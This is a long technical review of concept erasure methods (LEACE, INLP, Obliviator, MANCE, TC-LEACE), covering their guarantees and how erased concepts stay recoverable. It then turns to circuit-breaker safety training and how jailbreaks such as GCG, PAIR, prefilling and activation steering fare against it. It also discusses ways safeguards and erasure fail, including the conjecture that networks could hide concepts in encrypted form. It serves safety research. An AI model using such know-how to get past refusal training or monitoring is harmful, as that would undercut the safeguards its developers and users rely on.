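If the true label is available at run time, an even smaller edit is possible. Belrose and colleagues' "oracle" version shifts each class so that its mean matches the overall mean. In the example, if the classes are equally common and have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the mean squared edit falls from 1.5 to 1. The label is usually unknown at run time, but LEACE needs labels only for the data used to calculate the edit. LEACE also works for a concept measured on a continuous scale, but the guarantee then covers only squared error.

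In practice, the means and covariances come from a sample. He and colleagues point out that the guarantee therefore holds exactly on that sample but not necessarily on new data. If a fully trained linear probe scores at chance on the fitting data, that is no evidence that the erasure worked, because the algebra guarantees that result.

### Earlier linear erasers

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) treats erasure as a game between a projection and a predictor, and its method, RLACE, solves a relaxed version by gradient-based training. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), uses an orthogonal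 projection to remove the directions that covary most with the concept. Mean projection, described in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), removes the direction between the class means.

INLP removes more directions than necessary because the direction a classifier uses generally differs from the direction between the means. In the worked example, a version of INLP based on least-squares regression would first delete the direction (2, −1). The remaining activations would still covary with the concept along (0.2, 0.4), so a second round would have to delete that direction too. No other direction would be left, so every activation would become zero. LEACE and mean projection need to remove only one direction.

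Mean projection satisfies P · Σ_XZ = 0, and so does SAL if it removes every direction that covaries with the concept. Belrose and colleagues' theorem therefore implies that both methods achieve linear guardedness, which the methods' inventors had not been able to show.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, measured the side effects on BERT, a language model from 2018 that predicts words from the text on both sides. They erased 41 kinds of grammatical relation between words, then erased the same number of random directions as a control. These are the model's accuracies at predicting words, starting from 94.1%:

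| Method | Projections applied | Accuracy after erasing grammar | Accuracy after random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

INLP did less damage than random erasure, so its result can't show that BERT uses grammar. Erasing grammar with the other two methods clearly did more damage than random erasure. After LEACE, a new linear probe could still identify the relation 14.3% of the time, compared with 11.4% for always guessing the most common one. The theorem allows this because it covers neither accuracy nor data outside the fitting sample.

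### Gender in biographies

Belrose and colleagues' first experiment used short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They took one vector per biography from BERT's last layer and used LEACE to erase gender from it. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. RLACE came close to this result with a small edit but took about a hundred times as long, and INLP did not come close.

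Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only slightly after the edit, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The classifier also became fairer. For each profession, Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between the share of women and the share of men it classified correctly. The typical gap (a root mean square over professions) fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap in a profession and the percentage of women in it fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

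They then refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors. Accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158, so most of the improvement in fairness disappeared even though the vectors had not changed. The theorem allows this because it guarantees equal average scores only for women and men overall, while the gap compares women and men within each profession, such as female and male nurses. Choosing the profession with the highest score is also a nonlinear step, and Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell show that a classifier with several classes can sometimes recover an erased concept this way.

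A developer who wants fair decisions therefore has to measure the decisions. Erasure helped in this case, but how much it helped depended on a later training step that the theorem does not cover.

### Scrubbing every layer

A biography classifier has only one vector to edit, but in a language model, later layers can restore what an edit removed. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at each layer in turn.

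According to Belrose and colleagues, applying INLP to several layers of a transformer turns its output into gibberish. They also used INLP to erase part of speech (18 categories, such as noun and verb) from a single layer of BERT. It removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common category.

The erasers should be calculated one layer at a time, with the earlier erasers already applied. Calculating them all from the unmodified model would be simpler, but each eraser depends on the means and covariances of the activations it will edit, and an edit at layer 10 changes those at layer 11. For example, suppose the activations at layer 10 have equal class means but still contain the concept in a nonlinear form. The MLP in that layer can convert it into a linear form, making the class means differ in a new direction.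 Only an eraser calculated from these new activations will remove that difference.

Scrubbing therefore starts by calculating and applying an eraser at the first layer. It then passes the edited activations through that layer and calculates the next eraser from the output. Storing the activations took up to 500 GB in Belrose and colleagues' experiments. Recomputing them for each eraser avoids this storage, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

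The LEACE paper reports scrubbing part of speech from two families of open-weight models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia, using about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million for testing. The table shows how well each model predicted text afterward, in bits per byte (lower is better). The control erased a random subspace with the same number of dimensions at every layer. The last column is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is, not its context.

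| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
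| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random erasure made almost no difference, while scrubbing part of speech did great damage. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

That is probably right, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. SAL and LEACE erase the same linear information, yet the loss on LLaMA 7B rises to 3.24 with SAL and 1.73 with LEACE. Belrose and colleagues note that they would have overestimated the importance of part of speech if they had used only SAL. The LEACE figures could also be too high, because even the smallest edit at each layer may do unnecessary damage when repeated through the whole network.

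The control also has a weakness, because it matches the number of dimensions removed but not the size of the edit. Fewer than 20 random dimensions out of several thousand usually account for very little of the variation in activations, whereas the part-of-speech dimensions may account for a lot.

After scrubbing removed part-of-speech information, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to control a model this way. Nearly every word involves part of speech, so erasing a narrower concept might do much less damage, but we can't tell from this experiment.

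LEACE also caused a numerical problem that SAL did not. Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can lengthen a vector. In the worked example, it maps (0, 2) to (1, 2). At certain layers of some models, the activations grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by checking whether an edit increased the total variance and, if so, blending it with the orthogonal projection. The blend still erases the concept because both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero. In exact arithmetic, however, LEACE can't increase the total variance of its fitting data, because the part it removes is uncorrelated with the part it keeps, so numerical error seems the most likely cause.

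Belrose and colleagues wanted later experiments to target much narrower concepts and check whether behaviour changed as expected. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) did something similar in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, using a small transformer they trained from scratch to translate English into Japanese and convert sentences into logical formulas.

During training, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects. The model was then tested on phrases that described indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The full model got 47% of these new translations right, but Kumon and Yanaka found a part of the network that got 91%. They then erased two kinds of grammatical information from this part, phrase boundaries and relations between words, for each of the two tasks. Accuracy fell almost to zero in three of the four cases.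 The exception was translation without information about relations between words, which suggests that the network had partly learned another way to translate. They also erased narrower concepts, such as the boundaries of phrases that describe indirect objects.

These results make concept scrubbing more credible as a research tool, but they don't test whether it can stop a model from doing something that a person is trying to make it do.

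### Nonlinear readers and hidden information

If a model's output depends on a concept, its activations must contain information about that concept, so removing all of that information would prevent the model from using it. LEACE removes only the information that linear predictors can use. Belrose and colleagues say that guardedness prevents the model from using a concept only if the family of predictors is expressive enough compared with the model, which linear predictors are not. They justify erasing concepts from deep networks with linear methods by citing interpretability research, which has often found that networks store features in linear subspaces.

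"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" suggests building scrubbing into training, so that a network learns its task without linear access to a concept. But it leaves open whether training would get around the constraint by storing the concept in a completely nonlinear form. This seems a serious risk, because training would favour such a form if using the concept improved performance.

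Belrose and colleagues also doubt that their result will extend to all predictors. Other researchers had built nonlinear erasers with kernel methods, which apply a linear method after a fixed nonlinear transformation, and found that an eraser fitted for one transformation did not work well for others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, unless we know in detail how the data were generated, no practical method can both stop a general nonlinear adversary from recovering a concept and keep the rest of the activation useful.

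A footnote gives the reasoning. Erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as finding it, and in the worst case an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody could extract it in a reasonable time without the key. An eraser without the key could not isolate the concept, so the only safe course would be to destroy much of the activation. An outside observer couldn't read the concept either, but the network might be able to, because if training produced the encryption, later layers may well contain the key.

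This is a conjecture about the worst case, and nobody has shown that ordinary language models hide concepts in this way. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes existing nonlinear erasers as having only limited guarantees and offers a stronger one. Its method trains an encoder to produce a representation that is statistically independent of the concept, and a decoder to reconstruct the original vector from that representation and the concept's value. If the independence is exact, no predictor can recover the concept from the representation. Unlike LEACE, which achieves its weaker goal with a formula, this method has to achieve independence through training.

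## What can still be recovered after linear erasure

Suppose an activation x is a single number. In class A it is −1 or +1 with equal chance, and in class B it is always 0. Both classes average 0, so x linearly guards the class, and LEACE would leave every value unchanged because x and the class have no covariance to remove. But checking whether |x| is above 0.5 identifies the class every time.

A linear predictor can't compute |x|, but the single cut "x above 0.5 means A" is still right for half of A and all of B, which is 75% of the time if the classes are equally common. The theorem allows this because it doesn't cover accuracy. A single cut can come arbitrarily close to 100% accuracy on guarded data but can't reach it, because if all of A lay above the cut and all of B below it, their averages would differ.

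### How much a small network recovers

Real activations behave a good deal like this example. He and colleagues used four vision models to turn about 160,000 photographs of celebrities into vectors. The photographs come from CelebA, a dataset with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling". They erased one attribute at a time with LEACE, then trained new classifiers to find it again. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the averages over 85 pairs of attributes, with a range where the four models differ:

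| Classifier trained after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data that fitted the eraser | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new photographs | 0.538–0.554 |
| MLP, tested on new photographs | 0.863–0.903 |

Results are similar in language models. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased three concepts (sycophancy, gender and the safety of an answer) from the middle layer of 13 open-weight models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. After LEACE, an MLP probe with only 128 hidden units was still, on average, about 18 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common class. The gap varied widely between concepts, and linear erasure was nearly enough for sycophancy.

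The linear classifiers in the table score slightly above 0.5 on new photographs because the guarantee is exact only on the fitting data. He and colleagues show that the squared difference remaining between the class means, measured in whitened coordinates, is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of fitting examples. A model with wider activations therefore needs more labelled data for the same protection.

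Sharma and Khattar (2026), in *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, found a larger gap on pairs of image classes. An eraser fitted with LEACE still left 58.5–59.8% accuracy on new images, where guessing gives about 50%. They also found that rounding error alone can make an erasure look like it failed. On LEACE-erased features, a linear probe trained by gradient descent scored about 51%. A ridge regression probe, which solves for its weights directly, scored 83–96% on the same features when both the eraser and the probe used single-precision arithmetic (about seven significant digits), but about 51% at every other precision they tried. They recommend fitting erasers in double precision and auditing them with a directly solved probe, because a weakly trained probe can make an erasure look better than it is.

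Their main result is that linear guardedness covers a fixed representation, and does not extend to a model whose earlier layers someone may change.

### Labels that reveal an erased concept

A developer who erases gender from biographies will usually then train a classifier for something else, such as profession. A linear classifier with two possible answers compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so anyone who guesses gender from its answer is using that threshold as a gender test. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that if no such test predicts gender, the answers of these classifiers can't reveal it either.

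The proof requires a stronger condition than LEACE provides. It considers predictors that can output only two fixed probabilities, such as 0.7 and 0.3, so their loss depends only on how often they are right. In the one-number example, the data are linearly guarded in the ordinary sense, but the linear classifier "x above 0.5" still reveals about 0.31 bits of a one-bit concept. A yes means that the class is certainly A, and a no lowers the probability of A to one third.

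A simpler bound applies if a developer can show that linear rules guess gender with low accuracy. If there are equally many women and men, and the best linear rule guesses gender correctly 51% of the time, then the shares of women and men who get a yes from any two-answer linear classifier differ by at most 2 percentage points. Ravfogel and colleagues state this for a general margin ε above 50%, with a difference of at most 2ε. The bound holds no matter how unevenly the professions divide by gender. In their experiments with 15 pairs of professions, classifiers trained to predict profession from erased BERT vectors revealed much less about gender than the original vectors contained.

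With more than two answers the protection can disappear completely. Take the earlier example of a linearly guarded concept, present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Now give a linear classifier four labels with the weights

α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1), α(1, −1)

and let it choose the label with the highest score. At the point (1, 1) the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so it chooses the first label, and at each of the other points it chooses the label for that quadrant. With α = 3 it gives the right quadrant a probability of about 99.5%. Anyone who sees the label can look up whether the concept is present.

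Each of the four scores has the same average in both classes, so the leak comes entirely from picking the largest score. Ravfogel and colleagues extended the construction to any data that flat boundaries can divide into regions that each contain a single concept value. They also tested it on biographies from which RLACE had removed gender. When they deliberately trained the labels to encode gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of it.

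An ordinary profession classifier isn't designed to recover the erased concept, so it will probably leak less. The result is still a problem for language models because unembedding is also a linear readout, with one label for every token in the vocabulary. Earlier researchers had argued that this readout could not recover an erased concept because it is linear, but the word the model picks can still separate the classes even though the scores can't on average.

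### When the concept is tied to the task

Suppose a hospital shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but doesn't want the vectors to reveal who has had a chest tube. Doctors often use these tubes to treat pneumothorax. He et al. studied this case with CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. In this set, 88% of the images with a tube also show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the images without one.

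Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore make a good guess about the tube without looking at the vectors. He and colleagues call this imputation. Conditional leakage is the additional information the vectors reveal about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

Their proof, from November 2026, shows that LEACE can't generally prevent conditional leakage here without ruining the vectors for their purpose. Take any linear score computed from the erased vectors. Let m be its average without pneumothorax and m + d its average with it. Now suppose there is no conditional leakage in these averages, so that within each diagnosis the score averages the same with and without a tube. Then the overall averages are

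- with a tube: m + 0.88d
- without a tube: m + 0.11d

The two averages differ by 0.77d. LEACE makes them equal, so d must be zero, and the score no longer distinguishes the diagnoses on average. The same argument works for any binary task and attribute that are associated, with the gap between the two rates in place of 0.77. So if an eraser achieves guardedness over the whole population and keeps a linear signal for the task, some linear signal of the attribute must remain within at least one of the task's two groups.

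Harmful requests to a language model may be about chemistry more often than harmless ones are. If so, the same arithmetic applies. An edit that linearly guards harmfulness but leaves a linear signal for chemistry must also leave harmfulness partly readable among the chemistry requests or among the others.

He and colleagues' remedy is task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE). It keeps the LEACE formula, but the projection Π now covers two directions, Wc₀ and Wc₁, where W is the whitening matrix. Here c₀ is the covariance between the vectors and the tube label among patients without pneumothorax, and c₁ is the same covariance among patients with it. The edit removes both covariances. Once fitted, it is a single matrix multiplication and shift that needs neither the tube label nor the diagnosis. However, it loses guardedness over the whole population, because the erased vectors remain correlated with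 the tube label through the diagnosis.

The table gives AUROCs on the X-rays, using vectors from RAD-DINO, a vision model trained on chest X-rays. "Best attacker" means either a linear classifier or an MLP, whichever did better on validation data.

| What the classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone (best attacker) | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
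| Tube, within a diagnosis (best attacker) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis (linear) | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax (linear) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax (MLP) | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker still reached 0.771 within a diagnosis, keeping nearly three quarters of the original advantage over guessing. Two common audits would have missed this. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as LEACE guarantees. The best attack from the vectors alone reached 0.804, below the 0.886 that anyone can get from the diagnosis, so the vectors would seem to add nothing.

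LEACE mainly hurt linear classifiers for pneumothorax, whose score fell from 0.907 to 0.731. It had equalised the averages by making lungs with a tube look healthier, which made treated cases harder for these classifiers to detect than untreated ones. An MLP's score fell by only 0.021. TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the linear classifiers' loss with about the same conditional leakage. It therefore suits this hospital better than LEACE, but an attacker with an MLP can still recover the erased information after either method.

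Only 170 of the images show a tube without a pneumothorax, so some of the remaining leakage could be due to small samples rather than the conflict in the proof. But when He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same vectors they then attacked, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups after LEACE, against 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. Sampling error can't explain that difference. The conflict has a real but modest effect for linear attackers, and most of the 0.771 comes from nonlinear ones.

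On CelebA, the average conditional AUROC after LEACE was 0.860–0.900, depending on the vision model. Most of those attributes are only weakly associated, so this recovery is also largely nonlinear. For strongly associated pairs, TC-LEACE reduced the loss on comparisons between people who differ in the erased attribute by about two thirds. For weakly associated pairs, it was very slightly worse than LEACE because it removes up to two directions instead of one. In the planned comparison over all 85 pairs, its advantage in usefulness was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

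A defence can even increase leakage. An existing method for medical images subtracts from each vector whatever a regression on the protected attribute predicts. For a single binary attribute, this is the same shift as the "oracle" version of LEACE, which uses each patient's true label. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it raised an MLP's AUROC for predicting whether a patient had a tube by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unedited vectors. This happens because the method shifts the vectors of all patients with a tube by the same amount, including along the direction for pneumothorax, which separates them from patients with the same diagnosis but no tube.

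*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports a similar pattern from separate erasure experiments, in which low linear leakage over a whole dataset did not generally mean low leakage once the task label was known.

### Erasers built against nonlinear readers

To prevent every possible predictor from recovering a concept, an erasure method must make the edited activation statistically independent of that concept. Comparing a few averages is not enough to verify independence.

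*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, which uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC measures how strongly smooth functions f of the activation and g of the concept vary together, summing the squared strengths of all such relationships. In the one-number example, f(x) = x² would expose the concept. For suitable families of functions, HSIC is zero exactly when the activation and the concept are independent.

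Obliviator trains a network to reduce the HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between the edited activations and the concept. Training also keeps the HSIC high between the edited activations and the original ones, and with the task labels when they are available. A second step rearranges the result to make the useful information easier to preserve, and the two steps repeat. If the HSIC over the whole population reached zero, no probe of any kind could recover the concept. In practice, training reduces an estimate from a sample, so probes are needed to measure how much of the concept is still recoverable.

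After earlier nonlinear erasers were applied, classifiers could still predict the erased concept 8 to 14 percentage points above chance on three datasets, while Obliviator brought them close to chance. Obliviator also made the activations less useful for other tasks, by an amount that depended on the data. When researchers skewed a set of tweets so that the happy ones were mostly in African-American English and the sad ones mostly in Standard American English, erasing the dialect reduced accuracy at predicting sentiment more. The loss was smaller for activations from newer models such as DeepSeek's, especially when Obliviator could use the task labels.

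Akbari and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the loss of accuracy reflects what a particular model has learned and need not be inherent in the world. That can only be partly right, because if nurses in the data are mostly women, predictions independent of gender can't all be correct, however good the model is.

MANCE works more directly against probes. It trains an MLP to detect the concept and finds the change to each activation that would most reduce the MLP's confidence. It keeps only the part of that change along directions in which nearby natural activations vary, because an edit that stays among natural activations should do less damage to other concepts. It then takes a small step and repeats the process, training new probes every few rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and then removes the main differences between the classes' covariances.

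Avitan and colleagues compared erasers in 39 settings, pairing each of 13 language models with each of three concepts. They allowed each method to lose a fixed amount of accuracy on a second concept that it was supposed to preserve. Leakage is how many percentage points more accurate a new MLP probe is than always guessing the most common class, averaged over the settings where the method stayed within that limit.

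| Method | Leakage, 1-point loss allowed | Leakage, 10-point loss allowed | Settings at chance (1 point, 10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 5, 5 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 2.7 | 13, 17 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 19, 35 |

These numbers are impressive, but they look better than they are. At the strictest allowance, MANCE++ stayed within the limit in only 33 of the 39 settings, and its average leaves out the other six. For methods that run in many steps, the reported result comes from the step with the least leakage on the test data, which favours methods with more steps. The comparison with Obliviator is also uncertain, because *MANCE* gives both 13 and 39 as the number of settings where Obliviator stayed within the strictest allowance.

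The test probe is a small MLP, much like the ones MANCE trains against. Avitan and colleagues say they measured what one kind of probe could recover and did not prove that the concept was gone. A larger network trained on more than 7,200 examples might still recover it. Their method also takes about eight minutes on a modern chip to erase one concept, while LEACE takes a few seconds.

A simpler approach is to choose how many dimensions to keep. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes LEOPARD, which projects activations onto fewer dimensions so that the distributions for each class match. As fewer dimensions are kept, a nonlinear probe's accuracy in recovering the concept falls to near random. The ordinary version works less well when the linear signal is strong, so LEOPARD works best in stages.

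*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) proves a theorem about its encoder and decoder that covers usefulness as well as leakage. If the encoding is exactly independent of the concept and the reconstruction is exact, the encoding keeps as much information as any deterministic encoding that is independent of the concept. The proof assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept, and it does not show that training achieves exact independence and reconstruction.

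This guarantee against leakage is no stronger than Obliviator's, because both methods are designed to reduce HSIC to zero but can only estimate it. The new method does preserve much more useful information. With BERT vectors of biographies, a probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell to about 56%, roughly chance, while accuracy at predicting profession was about 74%. At the same level of leakage, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56%, or 61% when it had access to the profession labels. *LEACE* reports a profession accuracy of 77.3% in a separate experiment, but its method protects only against linear readers.

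Biographies are an odd test of the theorem, however, because gender and profession are associated in them, which violates its main assumption. The good result therefore supports the method but is only weak evidence for the guarantee. With vectors from a Llama model, the reported trade-off was 81% accuracy for profession and 63% for gender, so some gender information clearly remained.

### The price of perfect erasure

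*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on what any perfect eraser can keep. Write X for the original activation, Z for the concept and R for the erased activation. If R is independent of Z, then

I(R; X) ≤ H(X | Z)

The left side is the information that R still contains about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. Suppose X takes four values with equal probability, and the concept is present for the first two and absent for the last two. X then contains two bits, one of which is the concept, so at most one bit can remain after erasure. An eraser reaches this limit if it maps the first and third values to one output and the second and fourth to another.

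According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, an eraser can't reach the bound on retained information unless the classes have the same list of probabilities in some order. That seems too pessimistic if the eraser may make random choices. For example, if the two values with the concept have probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 within their class, and the two without it have 0.9 and 0.1, an eraser can use three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in both classes. It sends the first value to the first output, splits the second value between the second and third outputs, splits the third value between the first and second outputs, and sends the fourth value to the third output. The output then reveals nothing about the concept and keeps about 0.73 bits, exactly the bound.

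So a perfect eraser need not destroy much information, measured in bits. But a bit count doesn't measure whether the information is still usable. In the four-value example, each value with the concept shares an output with a value without it, and the bound is the same however they are paired. If the concept is gender, an eraser could give female nurses and male surgeons the same vector. Someone who knew each person's gender could still recover their profession, but a profession classifier without that information couldn't tell the two groups apart.

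The construction also assumes that there are finitely many possible activations, that their probabilities are known, and that each belongs to only one class. With GPT-4 text embeddings, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples. Their eraser then leaked less information about religion than other nonlinear methods that kept the embeddings similarly useful. This is a good result, but it falls well short of a guarantee. Because each activation is assumed to belong to one class, the eraser also has to identify the concept before it can remove it. This difficulty underlies Belrose and colleagues' conjecture about encrypted concepts.

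The conflict between whole-population and conditional guardedness remains even with perfect erasure. He and colleagues proved that when the tube and the diagnosis are associated, and the erased vectors are fully independent of the tube but still contain information about the diagnosis, someone who knows the diagnosis can infer something about the tube from them. Even if the two are not associated, independence may protect very little. Suppose the task label and the attribute are independent coin flips, and the erased vector records only whether they match. The vector is independent of the attribute, but anyone who also knows the task label can work out the attribute.

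In a transformer, two activations at different token positions can each be independent of a concept and still reveal it together. Attention combines them at the next layer, so even a perfect eraser gives no protection against this if it works on one activation at a time.

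## Circuit breakers and their re-evaluation

A circuit breaker changes a model's weights so that the model computes different activations when it starts to write something harmful, whereas LEACE edits activations with a fixed formula and leaves the weights alone. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* and argued that it should work against any attack. If they were right, it would stop attacks that get past filters and refusal training.

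### Why it should work against any attack

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. According to Zou and colleagues, a harmful request then puts the model into a "refusal state", a pattern of activations that leads to a refusal. The states that lead to a harmful answer still exist, and an attack only has to bypass the refusal to reach them. Developers can also train the model on known attacks (adversarial training), but this often fails against new ones.

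Zou and colleagues wanted to disrupt the internal activations that lead a model to produce harmful output. People can ask for bomb-making instructions in countless ways, but the instructions are much the same each time, so the activations behind them should be too. They call the method "attack-agnostic" because the representation behind a harmful output "is independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". A model also writes its answer one token at a time, so an attack has to keep working at every token, and the method has a new chance to interrupt the answer at each one.

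This argument works only if three things are true:

1. Whatever the prompt, a model can write a harmful answer only by passing through certain activations.
2. The training examples cover all of those activations.
3. Once training has rerouted the activations, they can't produce harm.

If all three conditions hold, no attack on the model's input can succeed. Zou and colleagues support them with experiments but don't prove any of them.

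### How the training works

The method, called representation rerouting, needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored model. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and some harmless questions that sound harmful.

Llama-3 already refused most harmful requests, so its circuit-breaker training included two adjustments. The retain set included refusals to preserve this behaviour. The training data also included harmful answers without the requests that led to them, because a request might put the model in a refusal state and the training would then disrupt the wrong activations. Including these answers reduced the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%. Without the added refusals, the rate was 0.6%, but the model was less capable.

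Let h be the original model's activation at some layer and token, and h′ the activation of the model in training at the same place in the same text. On harmful text, the loss is

L_s = ReLU( h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖) )

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so training stops pushing once the vectors are at right angles. On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the vectors:

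L_r = ‖h − h′‖

Suppose h = (3, 4). If h′ = (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24/25, so the rerouting loss is 0.96. If h′ = (4, −3), the rerouting loss is zero. The retain loss also depends on length, so h′ = (6, 8) has a retain loss of 5 even though it points the same way as h.

At step t of T, training minimises

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_s + α(t/2T) · L_r

Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both losses. Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained small added matrices in the layers up to 20. Training ran for 150 steps of 16 examples each and took about 20 minutes on one chip.

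Directional ablation removes the same direction from every activation. Rerouting instead moves each harmful activation away from its own original direction, which varies with the text, so a single matrix usually can't reproduce this change.

As with other fine-tuning, no theorem guarantees that success on the training texts extends to other texts. Unlike LEACE, rerouting can also reach its training goal, a loss of zero, and still leave a concept as readable as before. For example, rotating every two-number activation by a quarter turn, from (x, y) to (−y, x), puts each one at right angles to its original, but rotating back recovers all the information.

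The harmful answer probably breaks down because the layers after layer 20 keep their old weights and now receive vectors unlike any they were trained on. The model often starts a harmful answer and then lapses into gibberish. The activation vectors also tend to become much longer, although the rerouting loss doesn't depend on their length.

*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) describes a successor to circuit breakers that uses a distance instead of cosine similarity. The method pushes activations on unsafe text far from their originals, keeps those on safe text close, and penalizes changes in the model's outputs on safe text. It works best from layer 20 onwards.

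### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested two open-weight models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. These are some of the attack success rates, with the averages over all ten tests, one of which was simply the plain request:

| Attack | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
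| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Activation steering | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
| Average of all ten | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer, which some hosted services allow. The embedding and steering attacks require access to the model's internals. These three attacks account for two thirds of Llama-3's original average. On the seven tests that use only an ordinary text prompt, the average still fell from 17.8% to 2.4%.

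The training set contained none of these attacks, so the results are evidence of generalisation. However, Zou and colleagues chose the training settings using known attacks from HarmBench's validation set, so the method is slightly less attack-agnostic than it sounds.

Adversarial training generalised much less well. A version of Mistral trained against GCG resisted GCG better than the circuit breaker did, with 7.8% of attacks succeeding. But PAIR succeeded 59.9% of the time, and the average attack success rate over the ten tests was 31.7%.

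In a model that reads images, circuit breakers also cut the success rate of attacks using optimised images from 91.0% to 14.3%. When the tester forced a model that can call functions, such as sending an email, to begin with a function call, circuit breakers cut its compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14%.

Zou and colleagues' strongest model, Cygnet, combined circuit breakers with other representation controls and had an average attack success rate of 0.8%. The rate was 0.0% on every test except embeddings. A commenter on *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reported that someone jailbroke Cygnet in three hours.

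### What the protection costs

In the original tests, the models lost little capability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, Llama-3 went from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral from 7.60 to 7.53. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by half a point for Llama-3 and not at all for Mistral, though both lost about two points on HellaSwag, one of the six.

A later check found a somewhat larger loss than the less than 1% that Zou and colleagues reported, though it is still small. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that retraining Llama-3 from the official circuit-breaker recipe lowered its MT-Bench score by 0.18, about 3% of the unmodified model's 6.44 and similar to the drop from other defences. The published circuit-breaker version scored 7.20, higher than the unmodified model, which is odd because safety training usually lowers the score. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

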